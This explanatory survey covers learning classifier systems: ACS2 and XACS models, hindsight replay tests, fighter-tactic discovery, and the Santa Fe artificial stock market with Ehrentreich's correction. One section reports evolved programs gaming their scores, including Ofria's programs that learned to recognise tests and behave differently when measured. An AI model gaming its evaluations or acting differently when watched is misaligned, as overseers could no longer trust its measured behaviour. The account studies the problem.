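Holland suggested in 1990 that ordinary rules could predict the results of actions if their messages carried tags, extra digits that mark a message as an observation, an action or a prediction. For example, one rule might respond to a junction and a left turn by posting a prediction of the next place. A second rule could use this prediction to predict the place after that.

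Rick Riolo built the first classifier system that could look ahead in this way, CFSC2, in 1991. It could run through several cycles of internal messages before it acted. Each rule had a second strength that recorded how accurately it predicted, and this strength counted in the bidding. Riolo replaced the genetic algorithm with heuristics that created rules when nothing matched the current message or when no rule linked one cycle to the next. According to Bull, Riolo reported chains of rules that accurately mapped simple mazes, with or without reward. CFSC2 did what Booker had asked for, but Butz and Hoffmann point out that it had no way to generalise, and generalisation is much of the reason for using classifier systems. They also suspect that the tags caused more interference than benefit.

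### Rules with a condition, an action and an effect

In the late 1990s Wolfgang Stolzmann developed the anticipatory classifier system (ACS), in which each rule has a condition, an action and an effect. The rule predicts how the action will change the observation when the condition holds. Stolzmann took the learning method from a theory by the psychologist Joachim Hoffmann, who held that people and animals first learn which action produces which outcome, and only later learn the circumstances in which it does so.

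Butz and Hoffmann describe the successor, ACS2. In its conditions # is the usual wildcard, but in its effects # means that the digit will stay as it is. Every rule has a quality q between 0 and 1. With a learning rate β, usually 0.05, a correct prediction changes it to

q ← q + β(1 − q),

and a wrong one changes it to

q ← q − βq.

A rule becomes part of the model when its quality exceeds 0.9, and ACS2 deletes it if its quality falls below 0.1.

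For example, a robot might observe three digits that show whether a door is open, whether it is unlocked and whether a lamp is lit. With the lamp off, the robot pushes a closed, unlocked door for the first time, and its observation changes from 010 to 110. No existing rule predicted this, so ACS2 creates one that specifies only the digit that changed: "if 0##, push, then 1##". The new rule starts with a quality of 0.5, and three more pushes test it.

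| Before the push | Predicted | After the push | Quality of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 011 | 111 | 111 | 0.525 |
| 001 | 101 | 001 | 0.499 |
| 011 | 111 | 111 | 0.524 |

On the second of these pushes, the door is locked and the prediction is wrong. ACS2 lowers the rule's quality and stores the observation 001 in a list attached to the rule, called its mark. When the rule next predicts correctly, in situation 011, ACS2 compares that situation with the mark. They differ only in the second digit, so ACS2 creates a more specific rule, "if 01#, push, then 1##". The new rule inherits the original rule's quality and needs about thirty correct predictions in a row to pass 0.9. The original rule's quality drifts towards the share of its predictions that are correct, so if the door is locked half the time, its quality stays near 0.5 and the rule never becomes part of the model.

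ACS2 corrects some mistakes more directly. If a rule predicts that a digit will stay the same but the digit changes, ACS2 can immediately create a copy that specifies the change. Specialisation sometimes goes too far, so ACS2 also runs a genetic algorithm, in which mutation can only turn specific digits in a condition back into wildcards.

Since # in an effect means "unchanged", every rule predicts the whole next observation. Holland's definition allows a valid model to leave things out, but ACS2 cannot ignore a digit that changes independently of the agent's actions. If the lamp flickered at random, a rule that was right about the door would still often fail because it also predicted the lamp. Butz and Hoffmann list this among the main things to improve, along with the handling of chance in general.

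Other designs learn similar rules. *YACS* (Gérard, Stolzmann and Sigaud, 2002) finds them by a different method. Butz and Hoffmann report that it solved certain mazes with fewer rules in total than ACS2, though the finished models were about the same size. Bull (2008), in *On lookahead and latent learning in simple LCS*, removed most of the components and based fitness on payoff again. His system performed about as well as an equivalent one with accuracy-based fitness.

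### From single rules to a plan

Suppose the robot has also learned the rule "if #0#, turn the key, then #1#". It now faces a closed, locked door with the lamp off, 000, and its goal is to open the door. The pushing rule does not apply, because it requires an unlocked door. The key rule predicts 010, which meets the pushing rule's condition, and the pushing rule then predicts 110. The plan is to turn the key and then push. Neither rule contains this plan, and the robot can form it without ever having performed the two actions in succession.

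Long plans are harder. With four possible actions, there are more than a million sequences of ten steps. Errors also accumulate. If each of ten predictions is right nine times in ten, and their errors are independent, the whole plan works only about 35 per cent of the time.

### Latent learning in robots and simulated rats

In 1949 the psychologist John Seward let rats explore a T-shaped maze without food. He then placed them directly in one of the end boxes and fed them there. When he put them back at the start, most turned towards that box, although no turn had ever brought them food. Stolzmann simulated this experiment, and Bull reports that ACS behaved much like the rats.

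In *Latent Learning and Action Planning in Robots with Anticipatory Classifier Systems*, Stolzmann and Butz (2000) repeated a latent-learning experiment with a mobile robot. Their system learned the consequences of the robot's moves without reward and could use that knowledge to plan. In a second task, it learned to coordinate a robot arm with a camera. Here they combined planning with latent learning, so the system could pursue goals before its model was complete, and it needed far fewer trials to learn a complete model of a test environment.

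An internal model helps an agent only if the agent uses it to choose actions. Butz and Hoffmann demonstrated this with the lever-and-chain experiments of Colwill and Rescorla. ACS2 first learned, in 204 trials, which action produced which food. For the next 100 trials the lever and chain were absent, and one food lost its reward. In the final 50 trials both devices were back but produced nothing. Without any additions, ACS2 could not solve this task, because it chose actions mainly by the reward estimates stored with its rules, and the estimates for pressing and pulling had not changed.

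Butz and Hoffmann tried two remedies. In the first, ACS2 rehearsed between real actions. It looked for rules whose conditions matched another rule's predicted effect and passed their values back to that rule, much like the imaginary moves in Sutton's maze. In the second, it looked one step ahead before each choice and considered the value of the predicted result. Averaged over 1,000 runs, ACS2 with either method preferred the action that had led to the food still worth eating. In the version where noise and light reversed the foods, looking ahead produced a much stronger preference than rehearsal. Butz and Hoffmann acknowledge that the rats could have used either method or some other.

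Another of their simulations gives a reason for caution about behavioural evidence. Rescorla had trained rats with a light, a noise and a tone. When the light was on, pressing a lever produced one food and pulling a chain produced another. The lever produced the same food during the noise as it did during the light, and the chain produced the same food during the tone. He then turned on the light but gave no food for either action. Afterwards the rats pressed the lever less than they pulled the chain during the noise, and did the reverse during the tone, as if they had stopped trusting those particular links between action and food.

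ACS2 behaved in the same way without either remedy because its conditions cannot express "light or noise". It had instead learned a rule that applied whenever there was no tone. When the lever stopped working in the light, this rule lost value, so the lever became less attractive in the noise too. Butz and Hoffmann then added the quiet intervals that the real rats had experienced between signals. Neither action worked in these intervals, so "no tone" was no longer an accurate condition, and the preference vanished.

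### Learning a model and values together

ACS2 stores its reward estimates in the same rules that predict effects, and these two uses can conflict, a problem Butz calls model aliasing. Suppose there is food behind the robot's door only when the lamp is lit. The rule "if 01#, push, then 1##" still predicts perfectly what the door will do, so ACS2 does not need to specify the lamp. But pushing earns a reward of 1,000 with the lamp lit and nothing with it off. If both cases are equally common, the rule's reward estimate settles around 500. If another action always earns 700, the robot will choose it over pushing, even when there is food behind the door.

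*Generalized State Values in an Anticipatory Learning Classifier System* (Butz and Goldberg, 2003) introduced XACS, which separates the two tasks. One set of rules learns the effects of actions, as in ACS2. A second set, based on a version of XCS for learning numerical functions, learns how valuable each situation is. The two sets can generalise differently. In the example, the second set would learn that an open door is worth 1,000 with the lamp lit (111) and nothing with it off (110). When the lamp is lit, the first set predicts that pushing will lead to 111, the second values that result at 1,000, and the robot pushes.

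Bull reports that XACS outperformed ACS2 on blocks-world problems of several sizes, in which an agent rearranges blocks. Because XACS stores its values separately from its model of the environment, a designer can add a set of values for each task and keep a single model. The separation also lets the system explore deliberately, by choosing actions whose effects it predicts least accurately.

### Hindsight replay in 2026

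Latent learning lets ACS2 learn from every move, but only about places it visits, and its reward estimates stay empty until it finds a goal. Unold and Franczyk (2026), in *Preliminary Tests of the Anticipatory Classifier System with Hindsight Experience Replay*, tested two ways to learn more from each experience. With ordinary replay, the system stores up to 10,000 past moves and learns again from a random sample of them after each new one. With hindsight replay, when the agent fails to reach its goal, the system also stores the attempt as if some of the places it reached had been the goal, and gives it the reward for reaching them.

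One test was Maze 6, a nine-by-nine grid in which the agent senses the eight neighbouring cells and can move into any that are free. Unold and Franczyk ran each system 30 times. Each run had 2,000 exploratory trials, then 500 in which the system used what it had learned. They counted a possible move as known if a reliable rule predicted its result correctly. The table compares ACS2 with versions that replayed samples of eight moves. The hindsight version also added four substitute goals for each move.

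| | ACS2 | Ordinary replay | Hindsight replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial at which it knew 95% of moves | not reached | 239 | 384 |
| Highest share of moves known | 85.40% | 99.95% | 99.87% |
| Average number of rules | 415 | 382 | 3,205 |
| Reliable rules among them | 322 | 381 | 1,715 |
| Time for the exploratory trials | 36 s | 281 s | 3,746 s |

Hindsight replay learned the maze much faster than plain ACS2, but ordinary replay reached 95 per cent knowledge sooner at every sample size tested. This is unsurprising, because a substitute goal changes the reward for a move but not where the move leads, so it adds nothing to a model of the maze. Hindsight replay also attaches the goal to every observation, which probably accounts for part of the growth in the number of rules. The extra knowledge gained through replay barely affected behaviour. In the final trials, plain ACS2 took 5.61 steps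 on average to reach the goal, ordinary replay with samples of eight took 5.21, and the hindsight versions took between 5.38 and 5.80.

The other test, FrozenLake, is a four-by-four grid with holes and a slippery surface, so the agent does not always move in the direction it chooses. In the last 500 episodes, plain ACS2 reached the goal 46 times on average, and the best version with ordinary replay reached it 63 times. The hindsight versions reached it 30 to 36 times, and the slowest of them took over six hours to explore, compared with 13 seconds for ACS2. Unold and Franczyk suggest that the agent may slip into a place by chance, and that when the system treats this place as a goal, it learns a false connection between the action and the result. They caution that they tested only two small worlds and a few ways of choosing substitute goals, and did not run a full set of statistical tests.

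## Fighter manoeuvres and other solutions found by evolutionary search

Most of the classifier systems described so far learned mazes and logic puzzles whose solutions their designers already knew. *Classifier systems in combat* (Smith, Dike and colleagues, 2000) reports on a project that instead aimed to have a classifier system discover new combat manoeuvres for a fighter aircraft.

### Fighting beyond the stall

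The aircraft was the X-31, an experimental jet built by American and German companies. A wing that meets the air at too steep an angle stalls and loses much of its lift, and the pilot of a conventional aircraft may then lose control. The X-31 could steer by redirecting its engine exhaust, so it stayed under control with its nose up to 70 degrees from the oncoming air.

The Air Force Historical Foundation's *April 29, 1993* describes the first post-stall turn of 180 degrees, in which an X-31 reversed direction within a radius of 475 feet. The aircraft's sponsors wanted to show that post-stall flight gives an advantage in combat. The classifier system had to find manoeuvres that would use it.

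The system learned in a digital simulator called AASPEM, in duels between an X-31 and one opponent. In simulators of this kind, a researcher chooses the aircraft, their starting positions and the logic that guides them, and can then run engagements in batches. The system's rules chose manoeuvres, and it resembled Holland's early designs more than XCS.

The first opponent was a conventional fighter that never changed its strategy. Against it, the system found manoeuvres that exploited the X-31's ability to fly beyond the stall. Smith and colleagues call these tactics novel, and test pilots judged them favourably. The pilots' opinion is useful evidence because a high score could have come from a fault in the simulator, though they were still judging simulated flight.

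### Why a simple classifier system was enough

Older classifier systems often failed on much easier problems. Members of the project said theirs succeeded because it assigned credit and encoded actions differently from Holland's, and because its purpose was to discover tactics rather than to control an aircraft in flight.

*A Learning Behavioral Model of CGF*, by Meng, Zhao and colleagues, describes a later and much simpler system that illustrates why such choices matter. CGF stands for computer-generated forces, the simulated units in military exercises. The paper cites the fighter project as a precedent and applies a classifier system to a duel between two simulated tanks, one that follows fixed rules and one that learns.

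Each of the learner's rules has five digits that describe the duel and four that give commands. The first two digits record whether the enemy is beyond the gun's maximum range and whether it is beyond the minimum range. The next two record which side of the tank's heading and which side of the gun the enemy is on, and the fifth is 1 if the gun points straight at the enemy. The commands are to stop or advance, hold fire or fire, turn the gun left or right, and turn the tank left or right. For example, the rule 01001:0100 fires the gun when the enemy is within range and in its sights. Every combination of command digits is valid, so crossover and mutation cannot produce a meaningless action.

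When several rules match, the one with the highest fitness acts. Fitness changes only after the duel, when a rule that acted n times gains n if the tank won and loses n/2 if it lost. The genetic algorithm then replaces the weaker half of the 100 rules with newly bred ones, which start with a third of their parents' fitness.

This scheme gives credit to every rule in a winning sequence after a single duel, however early the rule acted. Holland's bucket brigade would have passed the credit back one rule at a time. But useless rules share in the credit too. Suppose the tank wins with probability p, and a rule acts n times in every duel without affecting the result. Its average gain per duel is

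pn − (1 − p)n/2,

which is positive whenever p is greater than one third. A tank that wins half its duels will therefore keep increasing the fitness of rules that do nothing for it.

Meng and colleagues ran a simplified version ten times, in which the tank and gun turned towards the enemy automatically. From the surviving rules they extracted one for firing and one for advancing, and both were identical to rules they had written for the other tank. This is good evidence that the system could learn, but nothing it found was new to its designers.

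The fighter project's third reason probably matters most for discovery. A system that searches for tactics needs to produce a good manoeuvre only once, because people can record the engagement and study it, whereas a system that flies an aircraft has to choose well every time. The discovery survives even if the next round of breeding destroys a rule the manoeuvre depended on. Many weaknesses of early classifier systems, such as fragile chains of rules and useful rules that died out, therefore do much less harm here.

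### When both aircraft learned

The test pilots' one objection was that the X-31's opponent never adapted. A manoeuvre that beats a single fixed opponent may work only because of that opponent's habits. Smith and colleagues responded by letting both aircraft learn. They report that both developed interesting strategies, but that the results were hard to evaluate because of the Red Queen effect, in which one side's progress can be hidden by its opponent's improvement.

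Two learners that improve at the same rate may each keep winning half their duels, as they might if neither had learned anything. They may also cycle through the same strategies. A climbing attack could give way to a defence against it, then to an attack that beats the defence, then back to the original climb, which works again because the opponent has lost the old defence. Researchers cannot tell these cases apart from the win rate, but they can learn more by saving a varied set of opponents and testing each new strategy against all of them.

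The search for unfamiliar tactics has continued since *Classifier systems in combat* (2000) in work such as *Multi-Agent Simulation for AI Behaviour Discovery in Operations Research* (2021), which cites research from the fighter project. AI has also flown real aircraft. According to Aerospace America, an AI-piloted X-62 flew dogfights against F-16s with human pilots in a programme run by DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency. For Have Remy, a later project on evading missiles, Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents, and engineers ran them through simplified and randomised scenarios in simulation. Randomising the scenarios makes it harder for an agent to succeed by exploiting one predictable situation. A Lockheed Martin executive told reporters that the project showed how a fully autonomous aircraft could perform evasive manoeuvres (Defense One, 2026).

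### A jump, a landing and a walk

The fighter project was looking for surprises, but evolutionary searches often produce them unintentionally. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 accounts from researchers who had evolved programs, simulated creatures and designs. Three of these accounts show very different ways a surprising high score can arise.

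Peter Krcah wanted to evolve simulated creatures that could jump, and he first scored each one by the maximum height of its centre of gravity. Many of the creatures were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm off the ground. Others were tall towers that scored well while standing still, because their centre of gravity was already high.

Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground, so a motionless tower would score almost nothing. By this measure, some very tall creatures appeared to jump nearly ten times as high as before. Krcah watched them and saw that each had a few large blocks balanced on a long thin pole. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground, fell head first and somersaulted, which swung its foot high into the air. This is specification gaming. The simulator had worked correctly, but both of Krcah's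 scores measured something that usually goes with jumping but can occur without it.

In 1997, Robert Feldt ran into a fault in the simulator while evolving software to stop aircraft as they landed on a carrier. The aircraft's hook caught a cable attached to two drums, and the software controlled the pressure on the drums. A good program had to stop the aircraft quickly but smoothly, so programs scored higher for putting less stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot.

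Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect scores almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no bugs in the evolutionary algorithm and began to suspect the simulator. He then discovered that some programs created simulated forces too large for the computer to store. The calculation rolled over to zero, as an old car's mileage counter returns to 000000 after 999999, so the simulator recorded no stress when the real force would have been enormous. Feldt's score described what he wanted reasonably well, but it relied on a false measurement. He later used what he had learned to develop ways of finding software faults by evolution.

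In the last case, the search found a solution that its designers had thought impossible. Antoine Cully and his colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to recover quickly from damage, such as a broken leg. They first evolved a large collection of gaits in a simulator, so that the damaged robot could choose a few to try. To keep the gaits varied, they classified each one by the fraction of time each foot touched the ground. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, searched for the fastest gait in every class. Dividing each fraction into five levels, for instance, would give 5⁶, or 15,625, classes.

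One class was for gaits in which each of the six feet touched the ground 0 per cent of the time. The team assumed this class would stay empty, but the algorithm found a gait for it. A video showed that the robot had turned onto its back and was walking on its elbows with its feet in the air. The scoring ignored the first few tenths of a second, so the robot's starting position did not count against it.

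The same process of variation and selection produced the elbow walk and the somersault, and both satisfied a measurement in a way the researchers had not imagined. Krcah wanted jumping and did not get it. The elbow walk did suit Cully's team, which wanted many ways of moving, because a robot with damaged feet might need it.

Researchers can also check a suspicious success more formally. Babak Hodjat tested an evolutionary system on a version of the multiplexer, a problem in which some digits of the input give the position of the digit that is the answer. The system found a solution with fewer rules than seemed possible. The team expected to find a bug in the scoring, so they tested the solution on every possible input, and it was right each time. The system had taken advantage of the order in which the program evaluated its rules. In the six-digit multiplexer, for example, it takes eight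 rules if they can apply in any order, one for each combination of address and answer. If the program always tries the rules in sequence, five are enough, because four can cover the cases where the answer is 1 and a final rule that matches every input can answer 0.

### What selection explains

Lehman and colleagues use a standard definition of creativity, which requires something to be both original and effective. Selection easily explains effectiveness, because it fills the population with whatever raises the score. But this means the results are effective only at scoring, unless the score measures what people want. Krcah's somersaulting creatures, for example, were creative if their task was to raise a particular block, but they failed if it was to jump.

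How original a solution seems depends partly on what the observer expects, and also on which solutions a search can easily reach. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved robots with two wheels and two light sensors that had to drive towards a light. The textbook solution is to control each wheel with the sensor on the opposite side, so that the robot keeps turning towards the light. Many of the evolved robots surprised the researchers by spinning towards the light in loops instead. Watson and Ficici found that a very large share of the possible designs produced spinning, while only a tiny share produced the textbook solution, because it needed a delicate balance. Spinning also kept working at high speeds and coped better with differences between individual robots.

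Selection also accounts for behaviour that looks like deception. Charles Ofria was studying self-copying programs and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, he measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates still rose eventually, because he had used the same inputs in every test and some programs had evolved to recognise them and stop copying. Ofria then made the test inputs as random as those in the normal environment. In response, programs evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could copy itself faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent while the programs were running.

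A program can do this without understanding that it is in a test. Ofria deleted the mutants that copied quickly during a test, which left those that happened to be slow there and fast elsewhere. The surviving programs contained information that distinguished the test from the rest of their world, but that is much less than a model that predicts the effects of an action.

In another experiment, Kai Olav Ellefsen and his colleagues evolved small neural networks that were supposed to learn which objects were safe to eat. The best networks ignored almost all of their sensory input. Food and poison had always alternated, so a network could succeed by eating after poison and abstaining after food. In Holland's terms this strategy is a tacit model, and a correct one, because it relied on a real regularity in the environment. The researchers had created that regularity by accident, and it disappeared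 when they randomised the order.

People cannot always explain what a search has found. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell two signals apart, and after 5,000 generations it did so perfectly. When he disabled parts that had no connection to the rest of the circuit, expecting no effect, it performed worse. The circuit had come to depend on subtle electromagnetic effects, peculiarities of that chip and the temperature of the laboratory. Its score had not shown that it would work only under those conditions.

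### Why the anecdotes do not give a failure rate

Lehman and colleagues asked for examples on mailing lists for researchers in the field and chose a "greatest hits" collection from the 90 submissions they received. The contributors became co-authors and described their own experiments, which helps with accuracy because they knew what they had expected and how they had found the explanation. The collection includes only cases that surprised someone who then remembered and submitted them, and that the editors thought were worth printing.

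The collection cannot show how often evolutionary search fails, because it reports only some of the failures and does not give the total number of runs. Thirty-two gamed scores would be a failure rate of 32 per cent in 100 runs, but 0.032 per cent in 100,000. Some of the 32 accounts also describe legitimate solutions or evolved art rather than failures. The share of submissions that the editors accepted does not help either, because it reflects their taste.

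Uneventful experiments are missing from the collected stories, which makes surprises look more common than they are, but exploits that nobody noticed are also missing, which has the opposite effect. Feldt became suspicious because his scores were nearly perfect, and Krcah because some jumps in his experiment were ten times higher than the others. An exploit that raised a score by 5 per cent might have passed for ordinary progress and gone unreported.

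Lehman and colleagues write that a mismatch between the intended goal and the actual score is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises researchers. Their impression deserves some weight because they are experienced practitioners, but their collection of cases cannot confirm it. The individual cases are much more useful for disproving claims that something cannot happen, since one verified example is enough. To estimate how often evolved systems game their scores, researchers would have to choose the tasks in advance, count every run and inspect unremarkable results as carefully as spectacular ones.

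## Adaptive traders in the Santa Fe artificial stock market

Every participant in a stock market can adapt, unlike the X-31's first opponent, which test pilots criticized for never adapting. The price participants are trying to forecast also depends on their forecasts. A share is worth more today if people will pay more for it tomorrow, and what they will pay tomorrow depends on what they then expect others to pay the day after.

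Economists usually assume that traders are identical, reason perfectly and know this about one another. The traders can then all calculate the same price, which equals the sum of expected future dividends, each discounted for the time until it arrives. In *Asset Pricing Under Endogenous Expectations in an Artificial Stock Market*, Arthur, Holland and colleagues (1996) argued that this calculation fails once traders may interpret the same news differently. Each trader would have to guess the others' forecasts, then their guesses about one another's forecasts, and so on without end, however well they all reasoned. Traders can instead work like statisticians, trying out several forecasting rules and relying on those that have done well. Arthur and his colleagues built a simulated market at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems, to see what prices such traders would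 produce.

The project began with a disagreement, which Ehrentreich (2004) recounts in *A Corrected Version of the Santa Fe Institute Artificial Stock Market Model*. The economists Ramon Marimon and Thomas Sargent predicted that artificial traders would quickly learn the textbook solution. Learning agents had done so in Marimon and Sargent's own simulated economy, where the good that was cheapest to store always became money. Holland and Brian Arthur doubted the prediction, and in 1989 they started building a market to test it. According to LeBaron, in *Building the Santa Fe Artificial Stock Market*, the team wanted to build little into the system in advance and leave most of it to evolution.

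### The market and its traders

The market has 25 traders. In each period they divide their money between a bond, which pays a fixed interest rate r, and a stock with 25 shares. The stock's dividend d follows the equation

d(t) = d̄ + ρ(d(t−1) − d̄) + ε(t),

where d̄ is the long-run average and ε is a random shock. The persistence ρ is 0.95, so 95 per cent of any departure from the average carries over to the next period. The number of shares that trader i wants to hold is

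xᵢ = [Eᵢ − (1 + r)p] / (λσᵢ²).

Here Eᵢ is the trader's forecast of the next period's price plus dividend, p is the current price, λ measures risk aversion, and σᵢ² is the variance the trader expects around its forecast. The numerator is the expected gain from holding a share instead of putting the same money into bonds. A simulated specialist sets the price at which the traders' total demand is exactly 25 shares.

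Each trader has 100 rules, whose conditions work like those in Holland's classifier systems. Twelve digits describe the market. Six "fundamental" digits compare the price with the dividend, and four "technical" digits record whether the price is above its average over the last 5, 10, 100 or 500 periods. The last two digits never change and so carry no information. In place of an action, each rule has two numbers, a and b, which give the forecast

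E = a(p + d) + b.

When the next price and dividend appear, the program updates each matching rule's running average of squared error. The trader relies on the most accurate of its matching rules. From time to time, a genetic algorithm replaces the worst rules (20 of the 100, in the version Ehrentreich describes) with altered copies or mixtures of better ones.

These rules predict how the environment will change, so they form an internal model. The model is limited because it doesn't predict how a trader's own order will move the price. Much of what the rules have to predict is the behaviour of other traders' models. As in XCS, a rule survives by being accurate. Arthur and colleagues believed that selecting rules by profit would give similar results but had not proved it.

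### The price when forecasts are right on average

As a benchmark, suppose that all traders make the same forecast and that it is right on average. Economists call this a rational expectations equilibrium. Assume that the price is a straight-line function of the dividend, p = fd + g. The expected dividend for the next period is ρd + (1 − ρ)d̄, so the expected price plus dividend is

E = (1 + f)[ρd + (1 − ρ)d̄] + g.

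Identical traders must hold one share each, and the demand equation then gives

E − (1 + r)p = λσ².

The right side is constant, so the left side cannot change when today's dividend rises by one unit. The rise adds (1 + f)ρ to E and (1 + r)f to (1 + r)p. Setting these equal gives

f = ρ / (1 + r − ρ).

With a persistence of 0.95 and an interest rate of 0.10, f is 0.95/0.15, or 6.33. An extra unit of dividend today raises the expected dividend by 0.95 next period, 0.9025 the period after, and so on. Discounted at 10 per cent a period, these increases also add up to 6.33.

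Suppose the average dividend and today's dividend are both 10, with λ = 0.5 and σ² = 4. The benchmark price is then 80, and the correct rule has a = 0.95 and b = 4.5, which gives a forecast of 0.95 × 90 + 4.5 = 90. Since 80 invested in bonds would grow to 88, each trader wants (90 − 88)/(0.5 × 4) = 1 share.

Suppose one trader relies on the rule "if the price is above its five-period average, forecast 0.97(p + d) + 4.5", and the condition holds. At a price of 80, the trader forecasts 91.8 and orders 1.9 shares. The other 24 traders still want one each, so the specialist has to raise the price to about 80.5. If the dividend and everyone's rules stay the same, the trader's forecast turns out about 1.8 too high, and the rule's accuracy record worsens.

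If all 25 traders used the optimistic rule, the price would be about 93.8. The rule's forecast would then be only 1.4 too high, while the previously correct rule's forecast would be 0.7 too low. A rule's accuracy therefore depends on the rules other traders use. When most traders are close to the benchmark, a rule that departs from it alone is less accurate, but rules that depart from it together can reduce one another's errors.

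### Slow and fast learning

Arthur and colleagues ran the market at two learning speeds, 25 times each, for 250,000 periods a run. The genetic algorithm ran on average every 1,000 periods in the slow version and every 250 in the fast version. They also changed how often rules recombined and how quickly a trader forgot old errors, but found that changing only the frequency of the genetic algorithm gave much the same results.

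With slow learning, the price settled near the benchmark, trading volume stayed low and the technical digits dropped out of the rules. With fast learning, the price still broadly followed the benchmark but showed temporary bubbles and crashes, and trading volume was about three times as high. Excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a bell curve and higher when extreme changes are more common, rose from 0.01 to 0.34. Large price movements and heavy trading each came in clusters and tended to occur together. Daily data for IBM shares showed similar patterns. LeBaron, Arthur and Palmer (1999) also reported in *Time series properties of an artificial stock market* that simulated prices were partly predictable from fundamental and technical information, as real ones are.

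Technical digits spread in the fast market, levelled off by about period 150,000 and showed no sign of disappearing in informal runs of a million periods. Arthur and colleagues concluded that technical trading, which uses patterns in past prices to forecast future ones, had emerged because rules that used the same signals supported one another. On this reading, economists who believed in efficient markets were right about markets where traders learn slowly, and traders who believed in market psychology were right about those where they learn fast.

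In early experiments, the team also saved the rules of some successful traders and put traders with those rules back into the market much later. These traders did worse than average, so the market had changed in the meantime.

The designers supplied the moving averages but wrote no rules for using them, so technical trading was unspecified only in a weak sense. Arthur and colleagues likewise said that they had built in the possibility of technical trading but not its use. They added that their procedure for choosing parents slightly favoured rules with fewer digits, so a digit had to be useful to survive. They also varied the settings and the learning mechanism, and wrote that the complex behaviour did not result from a deficiency in the model.

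### A bias in the mutation operator

Norman Ehrentreich, then at the University of Halle-Wittenberg, rebuilt the program and traced the spread of technical digits to a different cause, a fault in how the program mutated a rule's condition. He described the fault first in *The Santa Fe Artificial Stock Market Re-Examined* (2002), then in the 2004 draft and in a journal article, *Technical trading in the Santa Fe Institute Artificial Stock Market revisited* (2006).

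When the program mutated a rule, it selected each symbol in the condition with a probability of 0.03. A selected digit became a wildcard (#) two times in three and otherwise switched to the other digit. A selected wildcard became 0, 1 or # with equal probability. LeBaron and colleagues had said that these probabilities would on average preserve the share of wildcards, and they look balanced, since the chance of changing between a digit and a wildcard is two in three in either direction.

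But most symbols in the traders' rules were wildcards. Take 1,000 symbols picked for mutation, of which 50 are digits and 950 are wildcards. About 33 digits become wildcards, while about 633 wildcards become digits, which leaves 650 digits in place of 50. The changes cancel out only when half the symbols are digits. If P is the share of digits in a parent rule, the expected share in its mutated offspring is

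P′ = P + 0.02(1 − 2P),

because two thirds of 0.03 is 0.02. A parent with 5 per cent digits therefore has offspring with 6.8 per cent on average. Repeated mutation with no other influence would take the share to 50 per cent.

In the actual market the share stayed far lower, at about 5 per cent or less in Ehrentreich's runs of the original model. One reason was that the 1999 version penalised every digit in a rule, and another was a routine that put wildcards into rules that had not matched anything for a long time. Both lowered the share, while mutation raised it. The fast market ran the genetic algorithm four times as often as the slow one, so it also had about four times as many mutations. Comparing the two markets therefore could not separate the effect of faster learning from that of more mutation.

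LeBaron and colleagues had reasoned that digits would persist despite the penalty on them only if they improved forecasts. Ehrentreich found several signs that this was wrong. Even a very high penalty hardly reduced the number of digits. The number rose steadily as the genetic algorithm ran more often, with no threshold at which the market switched from one kind of behaviour to another. Technical digits were no more common than fundamental ones. Traders also used general rules much more often than specific ones, so a digit could be present in a trader's rules without much affecting its trades.

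### What the correction removed

Ehrentreich's corrected operator bases its mutation probabilities on F, the share of digits already in a trader's rules. Any symbol picked for mutation ends up as a digit with probability F and as a wildcard otherwise, so the expected share stays at F. The program does this separately for fundamental and technical digits.

With this change, most traders eventually stopped using conditions at every learning speed he tried, and in longer tests all the traders did. They forecast from the latest price and dividend alone, which is all the benchmark requires. The prices also changed, as shown in the table, which compares the original results of LeBaron and colleagues with Ehrentreich's, averaged over 25 runs. The first three rows describe the part of each period's price plus dividend that the previous period's total does not predict.

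| | Original, every 1,000 periods | Corrected, every 1,000 | Original, every 250 | Corrected, every 250 | Corrected, every 20 | Corrected, every period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess kurtosis | 0.072 | 0.004 | 0.320 | 0.001 | 0.050 | 9.046 |
| Runs in which a test found volatility clustering | 44% | 20% | 100% | 40% | 48% | 100% |
| Correlation with the previous period | 0.036 | 0.011 | 0.007 | 0.014 | 0.029 | 0.491 |
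| Trading volume | 0.355 | 0.244 | 0.706 | 0.271 | 0.876 | 1.359 |

At the original fast speed, the extreme price changes and most of the extra trading disappeared. Ehrentreich's explanation is that a rule with more digits matches less often, so the original traders had fewer rules to choose from and sometimes had to act on a bad one.

Learning speed still mattered in the corrected market. Traders who ran the genetic algorithm every 20 periods traded much more, and those who ran it every period produced very large price swings. Ehrentreich concluded that the original team was almost right, but for the wrong reason. The last column supports the original team's view only weakly. Its correlation of 0.491 means that much of each period's unexplained movement could be predicted from the previous period's, which is not true of real markets. Ehrentreich suspected that the model's economic structure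 broke down at that speed.

His correction also has a weakness. Once a trader loses its last technical digit, which can happen by chance, F is 0 and mutation cannot bring any back. The traders' eventual abandonment of conditions is therefore partly built in. Two other experiments make his interpretation more convincing. When he replaced the random dividend with one that alternated regularly between levels, the traders kept some of their conditions, forecast better for most learning speeds and earned more than traders who had none, so the system could find useful conditions when they existed. When original and corrected traders competed in the same market with the usual random dividend, neither group earned more, so the extra digits in the original traders' rules gave them no advantage.

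Joshi, Parker and Bedau offered another explanation of technical trading in *A Prisoner's Dilemma Causes Technical Trading*. They found that each trader in the Santa Fe market earned more by using technical rules, whatever the others did, although all would have earned more if nobody had used them. When Ehrentreich compared traders' wealth in the corrected market, he found that those with access to technical rules had only a slight advantage, and only while the price was still approaching the benchmark. He thought the earlier result probably came from this opening phase.

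LeBaron commented on Ehrentreich's drafts, and Ehrentreich credits the Santa Fe team with making the discovery possible by documenting their design and sharing their code.

### Comparing evolution with variation alone

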